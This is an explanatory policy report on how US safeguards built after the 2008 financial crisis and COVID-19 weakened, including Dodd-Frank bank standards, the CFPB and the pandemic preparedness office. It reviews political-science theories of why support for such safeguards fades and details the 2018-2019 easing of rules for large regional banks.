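# How safeguards built after the 2008 and COVID-19 crises eroded, and how AI crisis capacity could last

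## The safeguards created after 2008 and COVID-19

A post-crisis safeguard is a rule, office, power or fund that a government creates after a crisis to prevent or manage the next one. The United States created many after the financial crisis of 2008 and fewer after the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress, regulators and presidents have since loosened some of them and left others existing in name only. The same could happen to the people, powers, money and procedures a government would need in an AI emergency, because these also depend on laws, budgets and appointments that a later government can change.

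### The two crises

The 2008 crisis began in housing. Average home prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*, and household mortgage debt rose from 61 to 97 percent of gross domestic product. Lenders offered "subprime" mortgages to people with poor credit and repackaged the loans as securities, which investors bought. When home prices fell, nobody could be sure who held the losses. The large investment banks had thin reserves and relied on loans they had to renew every night, so doubt about a bank could be enough to make it fail. In the spring of 2008, the Federal Reserve, the central bank, helped JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns. In September, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and a day later the Federal Reserve came to the aid of the insurer AIG. Output fell 4.3 percent from its peak, unemployment reached 10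 percent in October 2009, and the net worth of households and nonprofits dropped from about $69 trillion to $55 trillion, according to Rich's *The Great Recession*. Estimates of the total loss range from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion, according to *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

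The United States was less prepared for the pandemic than it looked. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* notes that the 2019 Global Health Security Index had ranked the country first in the world for preparedness. Doctors confirmed the first American case on January 20, 2020. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a test within weeks, but public health laboratories could not get some of the first kits to work, and HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, later found weaknesses in how the CDC had developed them. Hospitals kept few supplies in stock. Alexander, Unruh and colleagues (2021) report in *United States response to the COVID-19 pandemic, January–November 2020* that nearly a third of healthcare facilities had almost run out of face masks by late March. The White House task force did not put the federal disaster agency in charge until March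 19, and the administration left most decisions about closing, reopening and buying supplies to the states. Vaccines were the main exception, and they drew on research and purchasing powers that dated from earlier health scares. By February 2024 the CDC estimated that 1,176,639 Americans had died, which *The future is now* considers too low.

### What Congress built

Congress responded to the 2008 financial crisis by passing the Dodd-Frank Act, with very few Republican votes. President Obama signed it on July 21, 2010. The law covers subjects from derivatives to shareholder voting, but three of its creations matter most here.

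The Dodd-Frank Act required stricter standards for large banks on capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and creditors suffer), borrowing, risk management, and stress tests, in which a bank has to show that it could survive a severe downturn. The standards originally applied to every bank with more than $50 billion in assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*. Congress raised that threshold in 2018. Large firms also had to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure.

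The Financial Stability Oversight Council was meant to address a different weakness, which was that each regulator had watched only its own part of the financial system. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and the heads of the financial regulators sit on it. It monitors risks across the whole system and can place a nonbank firm, such as a large insurer, under Federal Reserve oversight if the firm's failure could threaten the rest of the system.

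The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over consumer protection work that Congress had divided among several agencies. Goodwin explains in *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2010* that the foreclosures convinced many in Congress that borrowers needed an agency devoted solely to protecting them. The CFPB enforces most federal consumer finance law and gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than through an annual vote in Congress.

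From the start, the safeguards had opponents who thought they didn't address the causes of the 2008 crisis, as well as any who objected to their cost. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, concluded that it had been avoidable and blamed widespread failures of regulation, along with reckless management and too much debt. Three of its members dissented, rejecting as "too simplistic" the idea that too little regulation was the cause, as RTTNews' *Commission Cites "Widespread" Regulatory Failure As Cause Of Financial Crisis* reported. A fourth dissented separately. The experts GAO consulted in 2013 were also split over whether Dodd-Frank would make another crisis less likely or less severe.

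The pandemic produced fewer safeguards than the 2008 crisis. Congress never set up an official commission on COVID-19. A private one, the Covid Crisis Group, published its findings in 2023. Its head, Philip Zelikow, who had also run the 9/11 Commission's staff, summarized them in an interview carried in NHPR's *What lessons have we learned from the COVID pandemic?* (2023). He argued that the country had the science and was willing to spend, but did not know what to do and had not prepared to do it. Auditors had been raising much the same problem for years. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) lists 155 recommendations to the Department of Health and Human Services on leading and coordinating emergency responses, 91 of which were still open in April 2023.

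In December 2022, Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) to coordinate pandemic preparedness and response. The office was established by the PREVENT Pandemics Act, the first broad preparedness reform after COVID-19 began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*. OPPR replaced the temporary White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox. Paul Friedrichs, a surgeon and retired Air Force general, became its first director in 2023.

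The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* makes the office's director the President's principal adviser on pandemics and a member of the National Security Council. The director oversees emergency drills, must ensure as far as feasible that agencies act on the lessons, and reports to Congress every two years. The director's powers are more limited than these duties suggest. Other agencies may give the director information, but the law does not clearly require them to. The director may hire up to 25 people, but the law sets no minimum and specifies no funding amount.

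### The levels of a safeguard

As that last detail suggests, a safeguard exists at several levels, and a government can lose one while the others stay unchanged.

The statute is the most visible level of a safeguard, but it is often the least informative about whether the safeguard exists in practice. Since 2006, federal law has required the health department to develop a network for tracking public health emergencies in near real time. In 2023, GAO reported that the department still had not done so.

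Agency rules sit below the statute and turn its general instructions into specific requirements for firms. Dodd-Frank needed hundreds of them. Congress could demand tougher standards for large banks, but regulators had to work out much of the detail, such as how much capital was required, how to measure it, which banks had to hold it and from what date. An agency that used this discretion to write a strict rule can usually write a milder one later under the same law.

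Supervision is the continuing examination of individual banks. Examiners review a bank's affairs, tell its managers what to fix and rate its condition. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission laid much of the blame for the 2008 crisis on failures of supervision. In its view, regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. The Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending but did not, and examiners kept rating institutions as safe and sound, often until just before they collapsed.

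The Federal Reserve distinguished between these levels when it reviewed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender that collapsed in March 2023. It listed the bank's board and managers first among the causes. But it also found that its rule changes in response to the 2018 law had reduced standards, and that a shift in supervisory policy had made examiners less assertive. That shift in how examiners did their work would be hard to find by reading the rules.

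A safeguard can also lack staff even when its other parts are in place. About 8 people supervised Silicon Valley Bank while it counted as a regional bank. The team grew to 20 after the bank moved into the category for large banks in 2021. Legal powers are of little use if there are too few examiners to use them, or if the examiners have mostly worked on simpler banks.

The remaining level is money, where the two sets of safeguards differ sharply. Many of the agencies that carry out Dodd-Frank are funded by fees and other income rather than by appropriations, the money that Congress grants, normally by annual vote. Pandemic preparedness mostly depends on appropriations. In January 2024, a year after creating OPPR, Congress had still not passed that fiscal year's spending bills, and Amanda Jezek of the Infectious Diseases Society of America said in Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next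 pandemic* (2024) that "we're not quite where we need to be yet".

### How hard each kind of safeguard is to reverse

A safeguard created by statute is the hardest to undo. Both chambers of Congress have to pass a repeal and the President has to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber has to override a veto. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a repeal unless it has 60 of 100 votes. But certain budget bills need only a simple majority there, so a party with a narrow lead can cut an agency's funding even when it lacks the votes to abolish the agency.

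An agency rule is easier to undo than a statute because Congress doesn't have to vote. The agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, answers the important ones and issues the new version, a process that commonly takes a year or more. The main check is the courts, which expect an agency to give reasons for dropping a rule just as it did for adopting it. In 1983 the Supreme Court threw out the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. Congress can undo a rule that is only a few months old more quickly, through a special resolution that a simple majority can pass and the President can sign.

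A president doesn't need approval from Congress to remove a safeguard that a president created alone. An executive order lasts until a successor revokes it, and a president can reorganize the staff of the National Security Council, the President's own forum for security policy, with even less formality. The Obama White House set up the council's pandemic directorate, formally the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and the Trump White House disbanded it in 2018, both without needing approval from Congress.

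OPPR rests on both a statute and an executive order. President Biden issued the order, on preparedness, in April 2024, and editions of the U.S. Code print it beneath the statute. Any later president could quickly revoke the order, but only Congress can repeal the statute. The statute was still in the U.S. Code in May 2026, although by then the White House had left the office empty. A law that is hard to repeal protects an office's legal existence but does much less for the levels below.

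### Erosion, recalibration and policy drift

A safeguard erodes when it loses its protective effect while the risk it addresses remains. This can happen without any repeal, as it did with the stockpile of N95 masks. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* recounts that the federal government distributed more than 85 million of the masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not replace them.

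Suppose the family learns that a heat detector will respond to a kitchen fire but won't be set off by toast, and replaces the alarm with one. That is recalibration, a change to a safeguard justified by evidence that its costs exceed its benefits or that the risk has changed. Recalibration and erosion can look alike from outside for a while, since both involve removing the alarm.

Policy drift occurs when a rule stays the same but loses effect because the world it governs changes. It can erode a safeguard without anyone deciding to weaken it. This happened in American banking before 2008. Deposit insurance and other protections from the first half of the twentieth century still covered traditional banks, but a "shadow banking" system of lenders and markets outside those protections had grown to rival the traditional one in size.

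The definition of recalibration puts the burden of proof on those who want the change, which seems right, but that proof is often unavailable. GAO found in 2013 that there was no comprehensive data on what Dodd-Frank cost financial firms, and that its benefits were hard to quantify because they consist largely of crises that do not happen. People on both sides of an argument over a bank rule can therefore sincerely claim the more favorable term for their own position.

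### The cases in outline

The table also includes two older bodies that have lasted: the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees bank deposits, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

| Safeguard | Created | Legal basis | Source of money | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter standards for large banks | 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act, plus agency rules | Federal Reserve's own income | Congress raised the size threshold in 2018; regulators eased rules in 2019 |
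| Financial Stability Oversight Council | 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Charges on large financial firms | Released its last designated nonbank firm in 2018 |
| CFPB | 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act | Transfers from the Federal Reserve | Congress cut its funding cap in 2025 |
| Pandemic directorate | 2016 | Presidential decision | White House appropriations | White House disbanded it in 2018 and restored it in 2021 |
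| OPPR | 2022 | PREVENT Pandemics Act | Appropriations; no sum in the statute | Still in law, left empty |
| FDIC | 1933 | Banking Act of 1933 | Premiums from insured banks | Still operating |
| NTSB | 1967 | Acts of 1966 and 1974 | Annual appropriations | Still operating |

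## Why support for safeguards fades after a crisis

All five safeguards in the table that date from 2010 or later have since lost money, staff, legal force or reach. Scholars disagree about who causes such losses. Some blame the public for no longer paying attention, while others expect the public to lose interest anyway and focus on who keeps lobbying afterwards.

### Attention moves to other problems

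Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans seldom focus on one domestic problem for long, even when it is serious and unsolved. He described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts know about a problem but the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that the country can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn how much a fix would cost and that they would bear some of that cost. Interest then declines as some people lose heart and others get bored, usually while a newer problem is starting to cause alarm. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

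Downs expected the agencies and programs founded in the second stage of his cycle to persist almost always, and often to keep having some effect. His cycle therefore explains when governments create safeguards better than it explains how they lose them. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested the idea by measuring changes in federal organizations, supports the part about creation. It found that these changes peaked while public concern was at its height or just afterwards.

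Public support for a safeguard can also last after attention fades. Downs took the environment as his example, and Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, which reviewed a decade of polling, found that pollution had indeed largely dropped off the public's list of the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had lasted. A legislator who weakens a safeguard in the quiet years may be going against what most people want and still face no consequences, because few of them are watching.

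### Opponents stay organized

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily work for it, so a majority can lose even if its views don't change. A hypothetical rule might cost ten large banks $100 million a year each and save 100 million households $20 a year each. The households gain twice as much as the banks lose. But a household has little reason to study capital requirements for $20, especially since it gets the money whether or not it helps defend the rule. Each bank can hire many lawyers to fight the rule for much less than $100 million. Olson called a large unorganized group like these households "latent".

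*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) applies Olson's argument to financial reform. Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, regards investors as a latent group, and he thinks this explains why securities laws have tended to pass only after crashes, as far back as the South Sea Bubble of 1720. A crash makes investors angry enough that an ambitious politician can gain by organizing and representing them, and Congress passes a law over the industry's objections. Then markets recover, the politician takes up other causes, and the investors lose their organization. The industry keeps lobbying throughout, and by then the decisions have moved to places that few outsiders follow, such as comment periods on agency rules. Coffee calls this pattern a "regulatory sine curve" because oversight tightens after a crash and slackens as conditions return to normal. He rejects the view of some opponents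 that laws passed in a panic are so often bad that they should expire unless Congress renews them.

Coffee's argument implies a more specific prediction than any in Downs. If he is right, safeguards should weaken mostly when a few firms bear the cost, the changes are made in technical proceedings, and the firms have recovered, whether or not anyone has learned something new about the risk.

Explanations of why support for safeguards fades may underrate the groups that form in response to a crisis. In *After Dodd-Frank*, Ziegler and Woolley (2016) found that new organizations, and the expertise they could draw on, mattered a good deal to financial reform after the law passed. Small advocacy groups followed the rule-writing closely and did better against the industry than theories of business power would predict. But the study was written two years before Congress eased the law, so it shows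 only that such groups can hold out for a while.

### What the law changes after it passes

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several broad reforms for years after enactment to learn why some survive when their opponents return. He concluded that the reforms that lasted had changed the politics around them.

Airline deregulation is the clearest success. Congress began to end federal control of fares and routes in 1978 and later closed the agency responsible, the Civil Aeronautics Board. Airlines rebuilt their networks to suit the new system and new carriers entered, so after some years hardly anyone had a reason to bring the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 fared worse. It lowered rates and removed many special tax breaks, but the people who gained from a simpler code were scattered, and the committees that handed out tax breaks kept their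 power to do so. Congress gradually restored some of the breaks. Similarly, in 1996 Congress tried to move farmers off subsidies tied to crop prices but left the farm lobby as strong as before. When prices fell two years later, Congress began making emergency payments to farmers.

Patashnik studied a handful of cases, most of them not crisis laws, so his conclusion applies only loosely here. It does suggest that crisis safeguards are hard to defend because hardly anyone outside the industry makes decisions that depend on a stress test or an emergency drill. By contrast, a family may keep its savings in a bank because the deposits are insured.

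Jacob Hacker, also a political scientist, studied how social programs can weaken without a vote to cut them. In a 2004 article, *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, he observed that the main American programs had survived years of attack with their laws largely intact, while families were bearing more of the risk of illness and lost income themselves. Work, family life and employers' benefits had changed, and the programs had not kept up. Hacker argued that this process, called policy drift, can be deliberate, because opponents who lack the votes to repeal a program may still have enough to block every attempt to update it. For example, when the law fixes a minimum wage in dollars, inflation lowers its real value, so opponents can reduce it by blocking increases.

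Hacker expected drift where a law is hard to amend and leaves administrators little room to adapt it. The Senate rules that protect a safeguard from repeal can therefore also stop its supporters from updating it. Where administrators have more room, opponents can redirect a program from within.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters give politicians a reason to prepare. For nearly every American county, they matched presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending and with damage from storms, floods, earthquakes and fires. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so counties that always get hurricanes don't distort the result, and neither do elections in which the president's party did badly everywhere.

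Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. If relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. In a separate calculation from national totals, Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief spending. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government also spent far more on relief than on preparedness, averaging $3.05 billion a year compared with $195 million between 1985 and 2004.

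Healy and Malhotra also estimated that when a county spent 1 percent more on preparedness over two election cycles, damage in the following cycle was about 0.105 percent lower. Nationally, 1 percent of the spending came to $6.7 million and 0.105 percent of the damage to $49.4 million, so each dollar spent prevented about $7.37 of damage in one four-year cycle. Flood defenses last longer than four years, and including later cycles raises the total to about $15 per dollar spent, assuming that money could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere and that the defenses lose 6 percent of their value annually.

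The $15 figure is rough. Healy and Malhotra's standard error implies a 95 percent range of about $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle estimate alone. The $15 is also an average across projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably do less good. Even the low end of the range would cover the cost, but preparedness would then be much less of a bargain than the $15 figure suggests.

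They then tested some reasons why voters might ignore preparedness. Delay did not seem to explain it, since projects that a president started and finished within one term earned no votes either. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief that paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending goes to shared needs, and only 0.4 percent of it went to individuals.

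Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that many people are wrong to conclude that the public does not want prevention, because voters cannot reward spending they have never heard about. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent preferred the reverse. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention. The survey then described a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for disaster spending. Spending on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief.

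Supporting a hypothetical governor has no real consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Voters passed nine of the 11 prevention measures (82 percent) that legislatures put to them at general elections, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums. If one more prevention measure had failed, their pass rate would have been lower than the overall rate.

The two studies are compatible because survey respondents learn about the prevention spending before they give their opinion of it, while voters in an election aren't told about it. Voters can favor prevention whenever somebody raises it and never cast a vote because of it. Politicians may also misread them. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically believe the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

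Gilens and colleagues repeated part of their survey in the fall of 2023, when COVID-19 no longer dominated the news. Most people still put prevention first, but support for spending more on it had dropped 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as support for relief spending. Concern can fall much faster in the place that suffered. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two rebuilding priorities, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008, 2 percent of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The earlier question allowed two answers, which probably explains some but not most of the difference.

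### The prevention paradox

Healy and Malhotra suggested another reason, though they could not test it directly. To judge a flood wall, voters would have to know how bad the flood would have been without it, which they cannot see. A safeguard that works therefore removes the evidence that it was needed, a problem now called the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase in 1981 for a different problem, closer to Olson's, in which a measure does a population a lot of good but offers each person very little.

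A quiet period is weak evidence that safeguards work, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country has a 5 percent chance of a banking crisis each year, and new rules cut this to 2 percent. The chance of ten years without a crisis is then about 60 percent without the rules and 82 percent with them. After a calm decade, someone who began undecided about whether the rules work should be only about 58 percent sure that they do. Someone who began undecided about whether there was any danger in the first place should now be about 55 percent sure there wasn't. Meanwhile, banks have seen the cost of the rules in their accounts every year.

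The New Orleans levees are an earlier, slower example of fading support. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its effort to improve them. The completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina hit in 2005. In February 2001, the Bush administration canceled Project Impact, a program that gave communities grants to prepare for disasters. An earthquake struck the Puget Sound area the same day, and people later credited the program with limiting the damage.

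People defending a useless safeguard can also cite the paradox and point to the same quiet years. Researchers can tell a useful safeguard from a useless one by comparing places that prepared with places that didn't. Healy and Malhotra could do this because the United States has thousands of counties and frequent storms. Banking crises and pandemics are rarer and tend to hit the whole country at once, so the evidence for safeguards against them will usually be much weaker.

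### How often agencies end

Lewis (2002) found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that 251 of 426 federal agencies created from 1946 onward were gone by the end of 1997. Political scientists used to think that government agencies were close to immortal. Lewis gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Lewis then estimated what affected an agency's "hazard rate", its chance of ending in a given year if it had lasted until then. The rate was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the White House. It rose most, more than tripling, when one party had created the agency while controlling both and the other party now controlled both. Agencies created by statute were about half as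 likely to end as those created by executive action.

Berry, Burden and Howell found something similar for programs, which are smaller and more numerous than agencies. *After Enactment* (2010) tracked every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003. Changes in the party makeup of Congress strongly affected how long programs lasted and how large they were, so a program could lose much of its money without ending.

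Democrats held Congress and the White House when Dodd-Frank passed in 2010 and when the PREVENT Pandemics Act passed in 2022. Republicans controlled both branches in 2017 and 2018 and again from 2025, and most of the losses in the table date from those years. Lewis would expect this pattern, but a few cases in one country cannot confirm it.

Lewis's ideas fit safeguards from an earlier crisis less well. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) retested them on 63 federal organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, during the Great Depression. Only 16 still existed in 2007. More than half lasted 12 years or less, so they ended before Republicans had won back either Congress or the presidency. Of the organizations that ended, Democrats abolished 83 percent while they controlled both. Features meant to protect an agency, such as independence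 from other departments or a board in place of a single head, were associated with a higher risk of ending in roughly the first six years and a lower risk later. The sample is small, so the exact turning points deserve little weight.

Many of these endings were not losses of protection. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated both it and its functions, or if it changed its name, location and function while some of the work continued. Boin and colleagues counted every merger and every split. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Other agencies closed because their work was finished. The Depression-era relief organizations lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the other agencies, and by the time they closed, the poverty and unemployment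 they dealt with had largely receded. The Resolution Trust Corporation, which Congress created in 1989 to deal with failed savings institutions, closed in 1995 as planned. Lewis reran his analysis without temporary agencies and got much the same results for political turnover, but he could not remove the ambiguity about mergers.

The counts also miss losses that leave an agency formally in place. By Lewis's method, OPPR would probably still count as a surviving agency, since its statute remains in force even though nobody works there. The pandemic directorate would probably not count at all, because Lewis left out offices too small to be listed in the government's manual. According to *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004), abolishing an agency may be unattractive even to its critics because abolition is irreversible and replacing an agency is expensive. Cutting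 its staff or budget is easier to undo.

### Which explanation fits which safeguard

Coffee's account fits the bank rules, where identifiable firms paid the costs and had a strong reason to keep disputing the details. It does little to explain the closure of the pandemic directorate, which imposed no costs on any industry and was known to few voters. Downs's account and Healy and Malhotra's explain that closure better, since a president could close the office without expecting anyone to object. Both an organized industry and one of the two major parties have opposed the CFPB, so its troubles are weak evidence for any single account.

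Coffee would expect bank rules to loosen once the banks had recovered, whichever party governed, while Lewis would expect the danger to come with a change of party. By 2018 the banks had recovered and the Republicans had taken over, so the date of the easing doesn't show which account is right. The votes on the 2018 law are slightly better evidence, because some Democrats supported it, which is easier to explain with Coffee's account than with Lewis's.

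## The 2018 law and 2019 rules that eased requirements on large regional banks

Congress and regulators weakened the stricter standards for large banks in two stages. In May 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold at which the standards apply automatically from $50 billion to $250 billion. In October 2019, regulators decided which requirements would still apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. For a bank with about $200 billion, regulators made most of the specific changes, though accounts of the easing often attribute both stages to Congress.

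### The standards before 2018

The stricter standards came from section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act and applied to bank holding companies, which are companies that own banks. They covered capital, liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash when customers and lenders ask for it), risk management and living wills, formally called "resolution plans". The Federal Reserve also had to run a stress test on each of these companies every year.

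A bank with just over $50 billion in assets never faced the same rules as JPMorgan Chase. Regulators applied further capital and liquidity rules to banks with more than $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, which is roughly what borrowers abroad owe the bank. Many of those rules came from Basel III, an international agreement on bank regulation, rather than from Dodd-Frank.

The liquidity coverage ratio divides a bank's easily sold assets by the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress. A bank that expected to lose $40 billion would need $40 billion of such assets to reach 100 percent, the minimum under the full rule. Banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets and less than $10 billion in foreign exposure had to meet only a milder version of the rule, according to the Federal Register's *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity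 Requirements* (2019).

Regulators began easing the standards before Congress acted. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* reports that in 2017 the Federal Reserve stopped judging the quality of risk management in its capital plan reviews of simpler banks with under $250 billion in assets. Dodd-Frank also let the Federal Reserve raise the $50 billion threshold for some standards, including resolution plans, if the Financial Stability Oversight Council recommended it.

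The standards applied only to banks with a holding company, and at least one bank seems to have found them costly enough to reorganize. Zions, a bank based in Utah, got rid of its holding company in 2018, reportedly to escape them. This required the council's agreement, which it gave after finding no significant risk that Zions could threaten the financial system.

### What Congress required

The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 freed banks with less than $100 billion in assets from the stricter regime on the day the President signed it, except for some risk management requirements. Five American banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets at the time.

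For the eleven American banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, the automatic standards ended in November 2019, 18 months after the law was enacted. The Federal Reserve may still apply any section 165 standard to a bank in this range if it finds the standard appropriate for protecting financial stability or keeping the bank sound. *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, the current text in the U.S. Code, lets it do so for one bank or a group of banks.

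The 2018 law reversed the default. Previously, a $200 billion bank had to meet the standards unless regulators eased them. Now it is exempt unless the Federal Reserve applies them and gives its reasons, so the weaker rule holds if a divided or distracted board does nothing.

The Federal Reserve's own stress test was the main exception. Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to keep testing banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets "on a periodic basis", but did not say how often. Congress also changed "may" to "shall" in the section on adjusting standards to each bank's risk. This required the Federal Reserve to distinguish among banks, so it could no longer apply identical standards to every large bank.

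Congress removed some powers over a bank with $200 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve could not restore them. Most were emergency powers, such as the power to block a bank's mergers or force it to sell businesses if it gravely threatened the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks* notes that regulators had never used any of the emergency powers. Some also overlapped with powers that regulators hold over all banks, so the loss was probably smaller than it appears.

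### What the regulators chose

The tailoring rules sorted banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Finalizes Regulatory Tailoring Proposal for Large Firms* (2019) lists the measures the rules used: size, cross-border business, short-term funding from financial markets, nonbank assets, and off-balance-sheet commitments.

Category I contains the eight American banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system. Category II contains other banks with at least $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border business. Category III starts at $250 billion in assets, or at $75 billion in any of short-term market funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet commitments. Category IV contains the remaining banks, such as a fairly simple one with $200 billion in assets.

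The table shows the requirements for such a bank before the 2018 law and after the tailoring rules. It has two "before" columns because the old rules were much stricter for banks with large foreign exposure. The Federal Reserve made a similar comparison in its review of Silicon Valley Bank, which had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure from 2020, so that comparison shows a larger easing than it would for a mostly domestic bank.

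| Requirement | Before: foreign exposure under $10 billion | Before: foreign exposure of $10 billion or more | After: Category IV | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ratios | Standard ratios plus a buffer | Standard ratios plus a buffer, a supplementary leverage ratio and other additions | Standard ratios plus a buffer | Regulators |
| Paper losses on bonds available for sale | Bank could leave them out of its capital | Bank had to count them | Bank can leave them out | Regulators |
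| Capital plan | Every year | Every year | Every year | No change |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Milder version | Full version | None, unless short-term market funding reaches $50 billion | Congress made it optional; regulators dropped it |
| Bank's own liquidity stress test | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly | Congress made it optional; the Federal Reserve kept a lighter version |
| Federal Reserve's stress test | Every year | Every year | Every two years | Congress allowed a longer gap; the Federal Reserve chose two years |
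| Bank's own capital stress test | Twice a year | Twice a year | None | Congress made it optional; the Federal Reserve dropped it |
| Resolution plan for the holding company | Required, in practice about every two years | Required, in practice about every two years | None | Congress made it optional; regulators dropped it |
| Resolution plan for the insured bank, under a separate FDIC rule | Required | Required | Required | Not affected by the law |

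A Category IV bank with at least $50 billion in short-term market funding must meet a reduced liquidity coverage ratio, which counts only 70 percent of the expected cash loss. The bank that expected to lose $40 billion would then need $28 billion of easily sold assets. A Category IV bank with less short-term market funding doesn't have to meet this ratio, but it must still hold enough to survive 30 days of its own stress test. The bank designs that test, so the result depends partly on how pessimistic its managers choose to be.

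The change to paper losses matters most when interest rates rise, because the market value of older bonds then falls. Suppose a bank has $15 billion in capital and holds bonds that it bought for $30 billion and could now sell for $28 billion. Ignoring tax, it reports $13 billion in capital if it has to count the $2 billion loss, and $15 billion if it can leave the loss out.

The regulators' choice is clearest in the rules on paper losses and supplementary leverage. These rules came from Basel III, and the Congressional Research Service found that the bill left such requirements largely unchanged. Regulators nonetheless replaced the $10 billion test for foreign exposure that had brought some mid-sized banks under these rules with the much higher figure for cross-border business. The Federal Register notice describes the new framework as both consistent with the amended law and a product of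 the agencies' regular review of their own rules. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the capital and liquidity changes jointly with the Federal Reserve.

For the other rows, how much the Federal Reserve weakened the requirements depends on whether they are compared with the old rules or with the minimum in the new law. It let a $200 billion bank off several important requirements in the old rules, but kept several that the new law allowed it to drop, including annual capital plans, liquidity stress tests and monthly liquidity reports. Only the comparison with the old rules shows how much protection was lost. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure later blamed both "external statutory changes and internal policy choices".

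Banks that grew into Category IV also had time to adjust. A bank whose average assets passed $100 billion in the spring of 2021 would become subject to the stress test rules in January 2023. Because the Federal Reserve tests Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, the bank's first test would be in 2024, about three years after it passed $100 billion.

The Federal Reserve's board approved the rules on October 10, 2019, by four votes to one. Simpson Thacher (2019), a law firm, told its clients that Category IV banks would face "significantly reduced requirements". Deloitte's *Federal Reserve Board finalized tailoring Prudential Standards for foreign banking organizations* quotes Jerome Powell, the board's chair, as saying the rules "kept the toughest requirements on the largest and most complex firms". It also quotes Lael Brainard, who cast the vote against and saw little benefit to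 banks or the financial system to justify the added risk. Her dissent is evidence that the board knew it had a choice, because a member who thought Congress had already settled the matter would have had little reason to vote no.

### How the law passed

Support for a higher threshold had been building for years, including among regulators. In a May 2014 speech, Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor who led its work on bank regulation, suggested that "$100 billion, perhaps" might be a better threshold. A House Financial Services Committee report later quoted him to support raising it. The report also quoted the view that size should be only a first screen, followed by a review of the risks in each bank's business. Tarullo's figure would have exempted the smallest banks in the group but left a $200 billion bank fully covered.

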